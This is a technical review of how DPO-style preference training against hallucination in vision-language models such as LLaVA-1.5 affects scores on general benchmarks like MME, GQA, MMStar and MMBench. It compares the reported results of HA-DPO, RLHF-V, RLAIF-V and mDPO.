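# How training vision-language models against hallucination changes their scores on general benchmarks

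## Preference training against hallucination and the tests of general ability

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so a user can show it a photograph and ask what is in the fridge or what a sign says. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they assert things that the image does not support. A common remedy is to train the model further on pairs of answers, one faithful to the image and one not. This training changes the same network that the model uses to count, read text and follow instructions, so it can also change scores on tests that have little to do with invented objects. Nearly all the evidence on how much these scores change, and which training choices are responsible, comes from benchmarks.

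Researchers usually start preference training from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its image encoder, CLIP, turns a 336-by-336-pixel picture into numerical features. A small two-layer network maps those features into the space of word embeddings, and a language model of about seven billion parameters, Vicuna-v1.5, writes the answer. Its developers trained it first on 558,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 instruction-answer examples. The resulting instruction-tuned model is the base model against which researchers measure the effects of preference training. It is old and weak by the standards of late 2026, but *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) still used it for experiments because its data are public and anyone can repeat its training.

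Liu and colleagues give a clear example of hallucination by the original LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5. They showed it a beach with palm trees and a city skyline, told it to point out any factual error in the question, and asked what was happening in the desert. LLaVA described the skyline and the people enjoying the sunset, then added, "The scene is set in a desert". LLaVA-1.5 replied that the image contained no deserts. A hallucination can also be a single word. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper by Liu, Li and colleagues that introduced LLaVA, reports that the model answered "yes" when asked whether a fridge held strawberry-flavoured yogurt, although the yogurt and strawberries in the fridge were separate items.

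### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The two answers about the beach would make a preference pair, which is two answers to the same image and question, one marked as chosen (here LLaVA-1.5's) and the other as rejected (LLaVA's). *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple, 2024) distinguishes two ways of producing such pairs. In ranking, a person or a stronger model picks the better of several existing answers. For the VLFeedback dataset, for instance, GPT-4V graded answers from 12 models. In construction, a person or a model edits an existing answer to create the second one. For the POVID dataset, GPT-4V inserted mistakes into 17,000 existing answers, while for RLHF-V, human annotators corrected a model's mistakes. Data are on-policy when the model being trained wrote the answers, and off-policy when people or other models wrote or edited them.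 Most of the published datasets that the paper reviews are off-policy.

The training objective comes from work on text-only models. It rewards good answers and charges a price for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the image with its question, drawn from a dataset $D$, and $y$ is an answer. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward $r(x,y)$ is higher for better answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

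Earlier methods fitted a separate network to predict the reward and then used reinforcement learning to maximise it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed both steps in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). They started from the known exact solution of the objective, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

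$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard description of pairwise choices, the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers belong to the same $x$, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models:

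$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive when the trained model gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The logistic function σ turns β times the difference between the two log-ratios into a probability between 0 and 1. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

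The KL divergence is no longer a separate term. The constraint enters implicitly through the reference model, and β sets its strength (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Suppose training has already widened the difference between the two log-ratios to 10. With β at 0.1, σ gives a 73 per cent probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and the pair still contributes a fair amount to the gradient. With β at 0.5, the probability is 99.3 per cent, and the gradient from that pair is about eight times smaller. A larger β therefore lets the loss level off after the model has moved less. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), who apply the loss to vision-language models in *DA-DPO*, write that a large β preserves generalisation, while a small one favours the preferences at the risk of overfitting. They set β to 0.2.

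### The general benchmarks

The DPO loss has no term for counting, reading or reasoning, so researchers check those abilities by running the model on general benchmarks before and after training. A model's score can also rise or fall considerably with how it words its answers. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues add "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to questions from GQA, TextVQA and MME, and ask for the option's letter on MMBench and SEED-Bench. When they added such prompts to the training data of an early version, its MME score rose from 1197.0 to 1323.8, while its GQA score barely changed (47.0 to 46.8).

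MMBench is a multiple-choice test. The version that Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) revised in April 2024 has 3,217 questions across 20 abilities, from recognising image style to reasoning about social relations. Under its scoring rule, CircularEval, the model sees a four-option question four times, with the options shifted by one place each time, and gets the mark only if it is right every time. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on a single pass but almost nothing under this rule, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's score drops from 73.7 per cent to 62.5. To mark an answer, a program first looks for an option letter, and if it finds none, GPT-4 matches the text to an option. The GPT-4 step hardly changes the scores of the LLaVA models, because the program can read more than 99 per cent of their answers, but it added 23.2 points to VisualGLM-6B's score.

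SEED-Bench, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), is larger, with 19,242 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of image understanding and three kinds of video understanding. Its developers took the option with the highest likelihood under the model as the answer, whereas the LLaVA-1.5 evaluation has the model write the letter of its chosen option. Many papers report scores on only the image questions.

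MMStar was created because some questions in these tests can be answered without the image. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 37.5 per cent on SEED-Bench's image questions with the image withheld, compared with 24.3 for random choice and 65.6 with the image. The researchers discarded questions that more than two of eight language models could answer from text alone, then selected 1,500 by hand. These questions come from older tests, including 424 from SEED-Bench and 366 from MMBench, according to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024). Because MMStar shares questions with SEED-Bench and MMBench, lower scores on all three are not fully independent findings.

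MME, by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), consists of yes/no questions in 14 subtasks. Each image has two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions correct, so the maximum is 200. Ten subtasks (existence, count, position, colour, posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks, artworks and text recognition) make up the perception score, which has a maximum of 2000. The other four (commonsense reasoning, calculation, translation and code) make up the cognition score, which has a maximum of 800. Random answers score about 75 per subtask, or 750 for perception and 300 for cognition. The cognition score of 307.5 that Qiu and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.5-7B is therefore barely above chance. Because the subtasks differ greatly in size, one changed answer can change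 the score by up to 7.5 points in translation, which has 20 images, but by at most 0.75 in scenes, which has 200.

GQA and TextVQA require short free-form answers. GQA tests reasoning about objects and their relations in real photographs, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. Liu, Duan and colleagues criticise exact matching because it rejects "bicycle" when the reference is "bike". LLaVA-1.5 had also seen GQA's training images, so its 62.0 per cent reflects practice on that style of question. TextVQA questions are about writing in the image. Each has ten human answers, and a response earns full credit when at least three of them match it. In the LLaVA-1.5 evaluation, the model is also given noisy output from a text-recognition program, so TextVQA is harder when a model is scored without that help.

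The two remaining benchmarks use a GPT model as judge. LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), from the original LLaVA paper, has 60 open questions on 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches. GPT-4 reads a detailed human description in place of the image, along with the question, the model's answer and a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote from the description. It then rates both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The score is the model's ratings as a percentage of the reference's. Because the ratings reward detail, longer answers can score higher without any improvement in vision. MM-Vet, by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), has 218 questions on 200 images. Many questions combine abilities, such as reading prices and then doing the arithmetic. GPT-4 compares each response with a written solution and scores it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the benchmark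 score is the average as a percentage.

The base scores below for LLaVA-1.5-7B come from Liu and colleagues, except the MME cognition score, which comes from Qiu and colleagues. MMStar was released after the model, so Liu and colleagues' paper has no score for it.

| Benchmark | Form of answer | Scale | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (English) | option letter | 0–100 | 64.3 |
| SEED-Bench, all / images only | option letter | 0–100 | 58.6 / 66.1 |
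| MME perception | yes or no | 0–2000 | 1510.7 |
| MME cognition | yes or no | 0–800 | 307.5 |
| GQA | word or phrase | 0–100 | 62.0 |
| TextVQA | word or phrase | 0–100 | 58.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | free text | % of reference ratings | 65.4 |
| MM-Vet | free text | 0–100 | 31.1 |

### The hallucination benchmarks

Four other tests measure what the training is meant to improve.

- AMBER combines yes/no questions with free descriptions, which it scores both for invented content and for coverage, the share of the objects really in the image that a description mentions.
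- Object HalBench counts invented objects in image descriptions, as a share of answers and as a share of the objects mentioned.
- MMHal-Bench has open questions of eight types, and GPT-4 grades the answers for hallucination.
- POPE consists of yes/no questions on whether a named object is present, with an F1 score that penalises both false and missed detections.

The hallucination and general benchmarks overlap somewhat. MME, a general benchmark, has an existence subtask with the same kind of question as POPE, so fewer false detections alone can raise a model's MME score.

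### The alignment tax and the measure of a regression

Before this line of work began, safety researchers already worried that training for good behaviour reduces ability, and they called the loss an alignment tax. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the term in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) when they checked whether making a model more helpful and honest lowered its other scores. The best-known measurement followed in March 2022 with InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained on human preferences. Its scores fell on several public language tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation task. The researchers reversed much of the decline, with little loss of reward, by pairing each preference update with one that raised the likelihood of text from GPT-3's original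 training corpus. A stronger KL penalty reduced reward more and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. That result is a reason to doubt that a larger β fully prevents such declines, although it comes from reinforcement learning on text and may not carry over to DPO on images.

The effect of preference training on a vision-language model's benchmark score is the trained model's score minus the base model's score under the same evaluator, so a regression is a negative result. The evaluator includes the version of the questions, the prompt, the program that reads the answers and any GPT judge, and changing any of these can change the score. Without any preference training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 64.3 on MMBench in its own paper, 65.0 in the MMStar paper and 62.5 on the development questions of the revised MMBench. A paper that took its base score from one of these sources and its trained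 score from another could report a two-point change that training did not cause. The evaluator also matters for newer models. *PEAR* (2026) reports that the standard program could not extract an answer from some of its 7B model's responses because of the output format, so GPT-4o judged those cases.

Qiu and colleagues tested a DPO-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, using weights released by the developers of the BPO preference dataset. Compared with the base model, its score fell from 62.0 to 45.3 on GQA (16.7 percentage points) and from 66.1 to 57.8 on SEED-Bench's image questions (8.3 percentage points). MME perception fell by 101.3 points, from 1510.7 to 1409.4, while LLaVA-Bench rose from 63.8 to 70.5. The base scores for GQA, SEED-Bench and MME perception match the original LLaVA-1.5 paper to the last decimal. A rerun could reproduce them exactly, because the LLaVA-1.5 evaluation always takes the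 model's most likely next word. The scores would also match if they had been copied from that paper, in which case the differences on these three benchmarks would compare results from two evaluators.

Adding the three losses gives a meaningless total of 126.3, four fifths of which comes from MME only because its perception scale runs to 2000. The MME loss is 5.1 per cent of the full scale, or 8.1 per cent of the 1250 points above random guessing. Both conversions are defensible, so an average across benchmarks depends on which one its author chose. MME changes are easier to interpret in raw points, with perception and cognition reported separately and the maximum score given for each.

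## What the authors of the four best-known methods reported

The teams that developed the four best-known methods, HA-DPO, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and mDPO, mostly reported gains or no change in general ability. None reported a loss comparable to the 16.7 points on GQA that Qiu and colleagues list for one DPO-trained model. But none of them ran GQA, TextVQA or MMBench on their models, and the mDPO team ran no general benchmark. All these results date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, far weaker than the models of late 2026.

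### HA-DPO: pairs in a matched style

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced HA-DPO (hallucination-aware direct preference optimization). They took 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a photo collection with labels for an average of 21 objects and 18 relations per image. A vision-language model described each image in detail. GPT-4 then checked the description against the labels, both given as text, and wrote a corrected description if any statements conflicted with the labels. The researchers used the correction as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

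GPT-4 then rewrote both answers in its own style, keeping the errors in one and the corrections in the other. Three rounds of rewriting produced 6,000 chosen and 6,000 rejected descriptions. GPT-4 also turned descriptions into questions with a right and a wrong answer, which brought the total to about 16,000 pairs.

Without the rewriting, the chosen answer in a pair has GPT-4's phrasing and the rejected answer has the model's own, so DPO can lower its loss by favouring GPT-4's phrasing whether or not the facts are right. Zhao and colleagues compared these unmatched pairs with matched ones on MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model built here on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. To measure repetition, they calculated the share of four-word sequences in the model's descriptions that were distinct. It was 98.0 per cent before training. After training with β at 0.1, it was 90.0 per cent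 with matched pairs and 25.9 per cent with unmatched ones. With unmatched pairs, the model eventually repeated the same word or sentence over and over and could no longer answer questions.

They explain the failure with the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

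Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is β times the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. The remaining factor is the direction in which the pair pushes the model. Zhao and colleagues argue that when the two answers come from very different distributions, this push becomes too strong for the shrinking weight to keep training stable. Their plots show a much smoother gradient with matched pairs. A larger β makes the weight shrink sooner. At β = 1.0, 91.8 per cent of four-word sequences were distinct even after training on unmatched pairs, against 95.4 per cent with matched pairs. So the wording of the pairs can ruin a model at one β and do little harm at another. The experiment measured repetition in image descriptions and included no general benchmark.

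As a second protection, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\mathrm{sft}}}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

$D_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the data from the model's earlier instruction tuning. The auxiliary term rewards the model for still giving high probability to those answers, much as the InstructGPT team mixed in text from GPT-3's original training. Zhao and colleagues write that it serves to limit regression. But they set λ to 0.5 only for MiniGPT-4. For the other two models, InstructBLIP-13B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, λ was 0, which leaves plain DPO. The main runs all used β = 0.1, although in a separate test on MiniGPT-4 hallucination was lowest at 0.6. (In that test the results for 0.5 and 0.8 are identical in all five columns, so at least one row may be a copying error.)

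The paper's only general benchmark is MME. The abstract reports that MiniGPT-4's combined perception and cognition score rose from 932.00 to 1326.46, a gain of 42 per cent. InstructBLIP gained 71.32 points in perception and 0.71 in cognition, while LLaVA-1.5 lost 8.16 points in perception and 41.78 in cognition. In its running text, the paper describes the two gains and concludes that general capabilities clearly improved. It reports the losses for LLaVA-1.5, the model most later work builds on, only in the table.

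MiniGPT-4's gain mostly reflects a weak starting point. Before training, the model answered "yes" to 98.66 per cent of the questions in the easiest part of POPE, which explains its accuracy of 51.13 per cent. Answering this way also greatly lowers a model's MME score. A model that always answers "yes" gets exactly one of the two questions on each image right, so it scores 50 per subtask, or 500 in perception and 200 in cognition. MiniGPT-4 scored almost the same in cognition, at 198.21, and its perception score of 733.79 was slightly below the 750 that random answers would earn. After training, it answered "yes" to 42.20 per cent of the same POPE questions, and its accuracy rose to 86.13 per cent. Its perception score rose to 1092.18, well above chance, so the model could recognise a fair amount once it no longer said "yes" to nearly everything, but its cognition score of 234.28 was still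 below chance.

The changes for the other models fit this explanation. InstructBLIP answered "yes" to 69.43 per cent of POPE's hardest questions before training and 55.36 per cent after, and its gain was almost entirely in perception. LLaVA-1.5 had little bias on the easiest questions (51.06 per cent "yes"), so there was less to correct, and its MME score fell. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and their training differed. MiniGPT-4 was trained with the auxiliary term and a learning rate 50 times that of LLaVA-1.5. Some of its gain may therefore come from the extra instruction tuning, but the paper has no run without the auxiliary term, so the two effects can't be separated.

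LLaVA-1.5's drop in MME cognition score is uncertain, because one changed answer can move the score by up to 7.5 points and six could account for the whole drop. The base model's score of 355.71, measured by Zhao and colleagues, is also unusually high. Qiu and colleagues list 307.5 for the same model, and against that figure the trained model's 313.93 would be a small gain. The reduction in hallucination was modest too. GPT-4 judged that 36.7 per cent of the sentences in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained a hallucination before the training and 34.0 per cent after it.

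Zhao and colleagues published three different starting scores for MiniGPT-4: 932.00 in the table and abstract, 896.36 from adding up the figures in the running text, and 968.58 on the project page. The gain is similar in each case (394, 389 and 397 points), so it is safe to conclude that the score rose sharply. But the starting scores differ by up to 72 points, which is as much as InstructBLIP's whole gain.

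### RLHF-V: human corrections of single segments

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, avoided the style problem differently. They asked people to correct only the wrong parts of a model's answer, so the chosen and rejected answers are identical except at the errors. The annotators corrected 1,400 answers, which averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2 per cent of the corrections, positions for 20.3 per cent and numbers for 16.5 per cent. The rest involved attributes, actions and other errors.

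The researchers give two reasons for preferring corrections to rankings. Annotators often cannot agree on which of two long answers is better when each contains different mistakes. A ranking also does not identify which words led annotators to prefer an answer, so training may reward something incidental, such as a favourite phrase.

Their loss, dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), gives the corrected words more influence. Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. DDPO replaces that sum with a weighted average:

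$$\log\pi(y|x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma\,|y_c|$$

The unchanged tokens are $y_u$, the corrected ones are $y_c$, and γ was 5. If 8 of an answer's 64 tokens differ from the other answer, this γ raises their share of the total weight from 12.5 per cent to 42 per cent (40 out of 96). Dividing by N keeps long answers from getting an advantage, but it also means that the paper's β of 0.5 multiplies an average, which is far smaller than a sum over the whole answer. The loss therefore levels off later than it would in standard DPO with the same β.

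The base model was Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues call representative of the open models of the time. Before preference training, they fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of photographs with short questions and human answers. They also stopped cropping images during training, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. Comparing Muffin with the finished model therefore shows the combined effect of all three changes. On a set of 146 questions, human annotators found hallucinations in 74.7 per cent of Muffin's answers. The figure fell to 65.1 per cent after the VQAv2 stage and to 55.5 per cent after preference training, so half of the improvement came before preference training began.

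Yu and colleagues left out yes/no tests because they considered them a poor guide to long, open-ended answers. To measure what they call helpfulness, they used VQAv2 and a version of LLaVA-Bench with 30 questions each on conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning, which is different from the 60-question In-the-Wild set. GPT-4 judged the LLaVA-Bench answers. The conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, while description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. The average of the three fell from 88.9 to 86.7. Yu and colleagues call the results comparable to the base model's and conclude that the method does not sacrifice helpfulness. That reading is generous, since two of the three scores fell by more than four points, but with 30 questions per category and a GPT judge, the falls are not firm evidence of a loss either.

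A lower score on this test may also mean only that the answers became more cautious. LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 111.4 on reasoning in the same comparison, above GPT-4V's 106.7. But people found hallucinations in 72.6 per cent of its answers, and Yu and colleagues describe it as prone to long, less relevant additions. They also fine-tuned their own trained model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V. It then mentioned many more objects, but the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5 back up to 75.3 per cent, slightly above Muffin's original rate. For a model of this strength, more detail came with more errors, and a judge that rewards detail will give a lower score to a model that has learned to leave out doubtful things.

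VQAv2 provides the cleanest comparison in the paper. The finished model scored 80.0 per cent on a test set of 107,000 questions. So did the model that had gone through the VQAv2 stage without preference training, and a model trained with standard DPO instead of DDPO. There is no score for the original Muffin, because most such models give short answers only after special tuning. Preference training on these 1,400 pairs caused no measurable change on short questions of a kind the model had just been trained on. It is unknown whether that would hold for questions it had not been trained on.

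The researchers also applied the method to a stronger base model to build OmniLMM-12B, which scored 1637 on MME perception and 71.1 on SEED-Bench's image questions. These are good scores for a model of that size and period, but the paper gives no scores for the same model before preference training, so readers can't tell how the training changed them.

### RLAIF-V: answers sampled from the model itself

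Human correction is slow and expensive, and a largely overlapping team soon replaced it with open models in *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The model being trained writes several answers to the same question, using the same settings but different random seeds. Both answers in a pair therefore come from the same distribution and share a style without any rewriting. The data are on-policy, unlike HA-DPO's rewritten descriptions.

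To score each answer, the researchers use a language model to split it into single factual claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and turn each claim into a yes/no question. An open vision-language model then receives the image and each question, and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". The answer's score starts at zero and drops by one for each claim for which "no" is more probable. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, and the researchers keep at most two pairs per question. People agreed with the resulting preferences 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent when the open model graded whole answers directly.

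This score is biased toward answers with fewer claims, because they have fewer chances to be wrong. A model could learn to say less, which would lower its hallucination rate and possibly its usefulness. In the later version of the paper, Yu and colleagues discard pairs whose chosen answer is too short, so that chosen and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. They do not mention this filter in the May 2024 version.

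The method uses the standard DPO loss with β at 0.1 but repeats the training. Between rounds, the improved model writes new answers and the open model scores them to make new training pairs. The researchers ran four rounds with 4,000 questions each. They drew the questions from a wide range of datasets, including ones on general question answering, landmarks, film scenes and written text (TextVQA), whereas HA-DPO's pairs all concern Visual Genome images. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B to score its answers, and OmniLMM-12B, which scored its own.

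To test the value of training on a model's own answers, Yu and colleagues took the questions from the RLHF-V dataset and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on different pairs of answers to them. When both answers in each pair were sampled from the model, 10.1 per cent of its image descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object. When human-corrected answers replaced the preferred ones, this rose to 25.7 per cent, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. Yu and colleagues suspect that mixing sources introduced superficial differences for the model to learn. The same concern led the HA-DPO team to rewrite its pairs. Yu and colleagues reported only hallucination benchmarks for this comparison, so it does not show whether the mixed pairs also hurt general ability.

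The May 2024 version of the paper by Yu and colleagues listed two tests of helpfulness, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) and MMStar. The later version keeps only MMStar, where LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 33.3 to 35.4 per cent and OmniLMM-12B from 39.7 to 40.9, or about 32 and 18 more correct answers out of 1,500. The researchers conclude that the method does not sacrifice performance on other tasks. OpenBMB, which released the trained 7B model, also advertises that the model maintains its general abilities, and still cites both tests.

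The MMStar results count against the idea that preference training always lowers general scores, because two different base models improved on a test designed so that guessing from the text alone helps little. But a single multiple-choice test cannot support a claim about other tasks in general. Unlike GQA and TextVQA, MMStar does not require short free-form answers, and a model's written answers can change while it keeps its ability to pick an option letter.

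The paper's own benchmark, RefoMB, gives some further evidence. The researchers class it as a test of trustworthiness, but one of its two measures, the overall win rate, also covers helpfulness. GPT-4 compares the model's answer with GPT-4V's, using a thorough human-checked description of the image (706 words on average). LLaVA-1.5's overall win rate rose from 16.2 to 22.5 per cent on the 99 development questions, but only from 15.5 to 18.2 per cent on the 261 test questions. OmniLMM's rose by 9.8 and 9.4 points on the same two sets.

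RefoMB's results for individual skills are too noisy to use. For reading text in images, LLaVA-1.5's win rate rose from 4.6 to 18.2 per cent on the development set, which has 11 such questions, but fell from 19.6 to 17.9 per cent on the test set, which has 28. OmniLMM's win rate fell from 19.7 to 4.6 per cent on the development set and rose from 14.3 to 16.7 per cent on the test set. RefoMB therefore cannot replace general benchmarks such as TextVQA for measuring reading.

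### mDPO: preferences between images

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) looked for the problem in the loss, while the other three papers looked for it mainly in the data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once normally and once with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. DPO had apparently taught the model which answers sound preferable, with little regard to the image. If so, training could even weaken the model's use of images, which might lower its scores on general visual tests.

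Their remedy adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoPO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AncPO}}$$

The image-preference term (CoPO, for conditional preference optimization) keeps the answer the same and changes the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x',y_w)\big)$$

As before, $\hat r$ is β times the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Here $x$ is the original image with its question, and $x'$ is the same question with a damaged version of the image. Training lowers this loss by making the chosen answer more probable with the original image than with the damaged one, relative to the reference model. The text is identical in both cases, so the model must use the image to do this. The researchers made the damaged image by random cropping, at a setting they give as 0–20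 per cent of the image. Cropping worked better than substituting an unrelated picture, which was too easy for the model to distinguish from the original.

The anchor term deals with a different weakness of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AncPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\delta\big)$$

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss is the same when these are +10 and 0 as when they are −5 and −15, although in the second case the chosen answer has become less probable than it was before training. Wang and colleagues often saw such declines. With δ at their default of 0 and β at 0.1, the anchor loss is 0.31 in the first case and 0.97 in the second, so training now favours raising the probability of the chosen answer. In principle this should also protect general ability, since the chosen answers are usually good.

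The pairs come from VLFeedback, so most of the answers are off-policy. The researchers trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B for three epochs and compared mDPO with standard DPO under the same settings. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 gives up to six points, Bunny scored 2.11 before training, 2.28 after DPO and 2.96 after mDPO. LLaVA-1.5 scored 2.19, 2.14 and 2.39. Removing the image term from mDPO lowered Bunny's score to 2.36, and removing the anchor lowered it to 2.50.

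The mDPO paper reports no results on general benchmarks. Its three tests, MMHal-Bench, Object HalBench and AMBER, all measure hallucination and, according to its limitations section, cover a narrow range of tasks. The abstract's statement that mDPO significantly improves model performance is therefore based only on hallucination tests.

Two results within those tests bear on general ability. One is AMBER's coverage score, the share of labelled objects that the model mentions. For Bunny, coverage fell from 75.6 to 67.4 per cent with mDPO, but only to 74.1 per cent with standard DPO. Wang and colleagues call the decrease minor in view of the drop in hallucination, but it means the model left out about a third of the labelled objects, up from about a quarter. mDPO does not always lower coverage, since LLaVA-1.5's score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.4 per cent.

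Bunny's overall score on MMHal-Bench rose, but the change varied by type of question. Almost half of the total gain came from questions with a false premise, where the score rose from 0.83 to 4.17. Counting improved from 2.33 to 3.50. But questions about attributes, such as colour, fell from 3.92 to 3.08, and comparisons fell from 2.17 to 2.00. The whole benchmark has only 96 questions, so these two declines may be due to chance. Still, a better average on a hallucination benchmark can hide a decline on ordinary visual questions, and only a larger general test could settle whether one took place.

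### The reported changes compared

No two of the four papers give a before-and-after comparison on the same general benchmark, so readers cannot rank the methods from their figures. The base models also differ, and later papers sometimes confuse them. Wang and colleagues, for example, list RLHF-V's scores under LLaVA-1.5-13B in their table of reference results, although the scores come from the model built on Muffin. Anyone who calculated RLHF-V's effect from that table would use the wrong baseline.

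The table below collects the before-and-after results on general benchmarks described above. The RLAIF-V results come from the later version of the paper, so the table omits the LLaVA-Bench results in the May 2024 version. The developers ran all the evaluations, using GPT-4 to score the LLaVA-Bench answers. The VQAv2 row uses Muffin after its VQAv2 tuning as the baseline, so it shows the effect of the preference stage alone. The baseline in the LLaVA-Bench row is the original Muffin, so that difference also reflects the other changes to its training.

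| Method | Base model | General test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 7B) | MME perception | 733.79 | 1092.18 | +358.39 |
| | | MME cognition | 198.21 | 234.28 | +36.07 |
| HA-DPO | InstructBLIP-13B | MME perception | 1344.91 | 1416.23 | +71.32 |
| | | MME cognition | 232.50 | 233.21 | +0.71 |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME perception | 1510.74 | 1502.58 | −8.16 |
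| | | MME cognition | 355.71 | 313.93 | −41.78 |
| RLHF-V | Muffin-13B | LLaVA-Bench, conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 | +3.8 |
| | | LLaVA-Bench, description | 79.7 | 75.3 | −4.4 |
| | | LLaVA-Bench, reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 | −6.1 |
| RLHF-V | Muffin-13B, tuned on VQAv2 | VQAv2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar | 33.3 | 35.4 | +2.1 |
| RLAIF-V | OmniLMM-12B | MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 | +1.2 |
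| mDPO | Bunny-v1.0-3B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | – | – | – |

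## Which general tests later papers report and which they leave out

The four earlier teams had no general benchmark in common, and later researchers have not settled on one either. In the six later papers compared here, which are only a selection, researchers train against hallucination with preference pairs. One paper dates from 2024 and five from 2025 and 2026. All six teams trained the same base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, so they could have reported scores on the same general benchmarks.

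Their methods differ mainly in where the rejected answer comes from and what the loss compares:

- **CHAIR-DPO.** Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, have the model write two answers. An object detector then determines which one names the smaller share of absent objects.
- **TARS.** Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *TARS*, mask or replace the words in a question that have least to do with the image, so that the model cannot lean on them during training.
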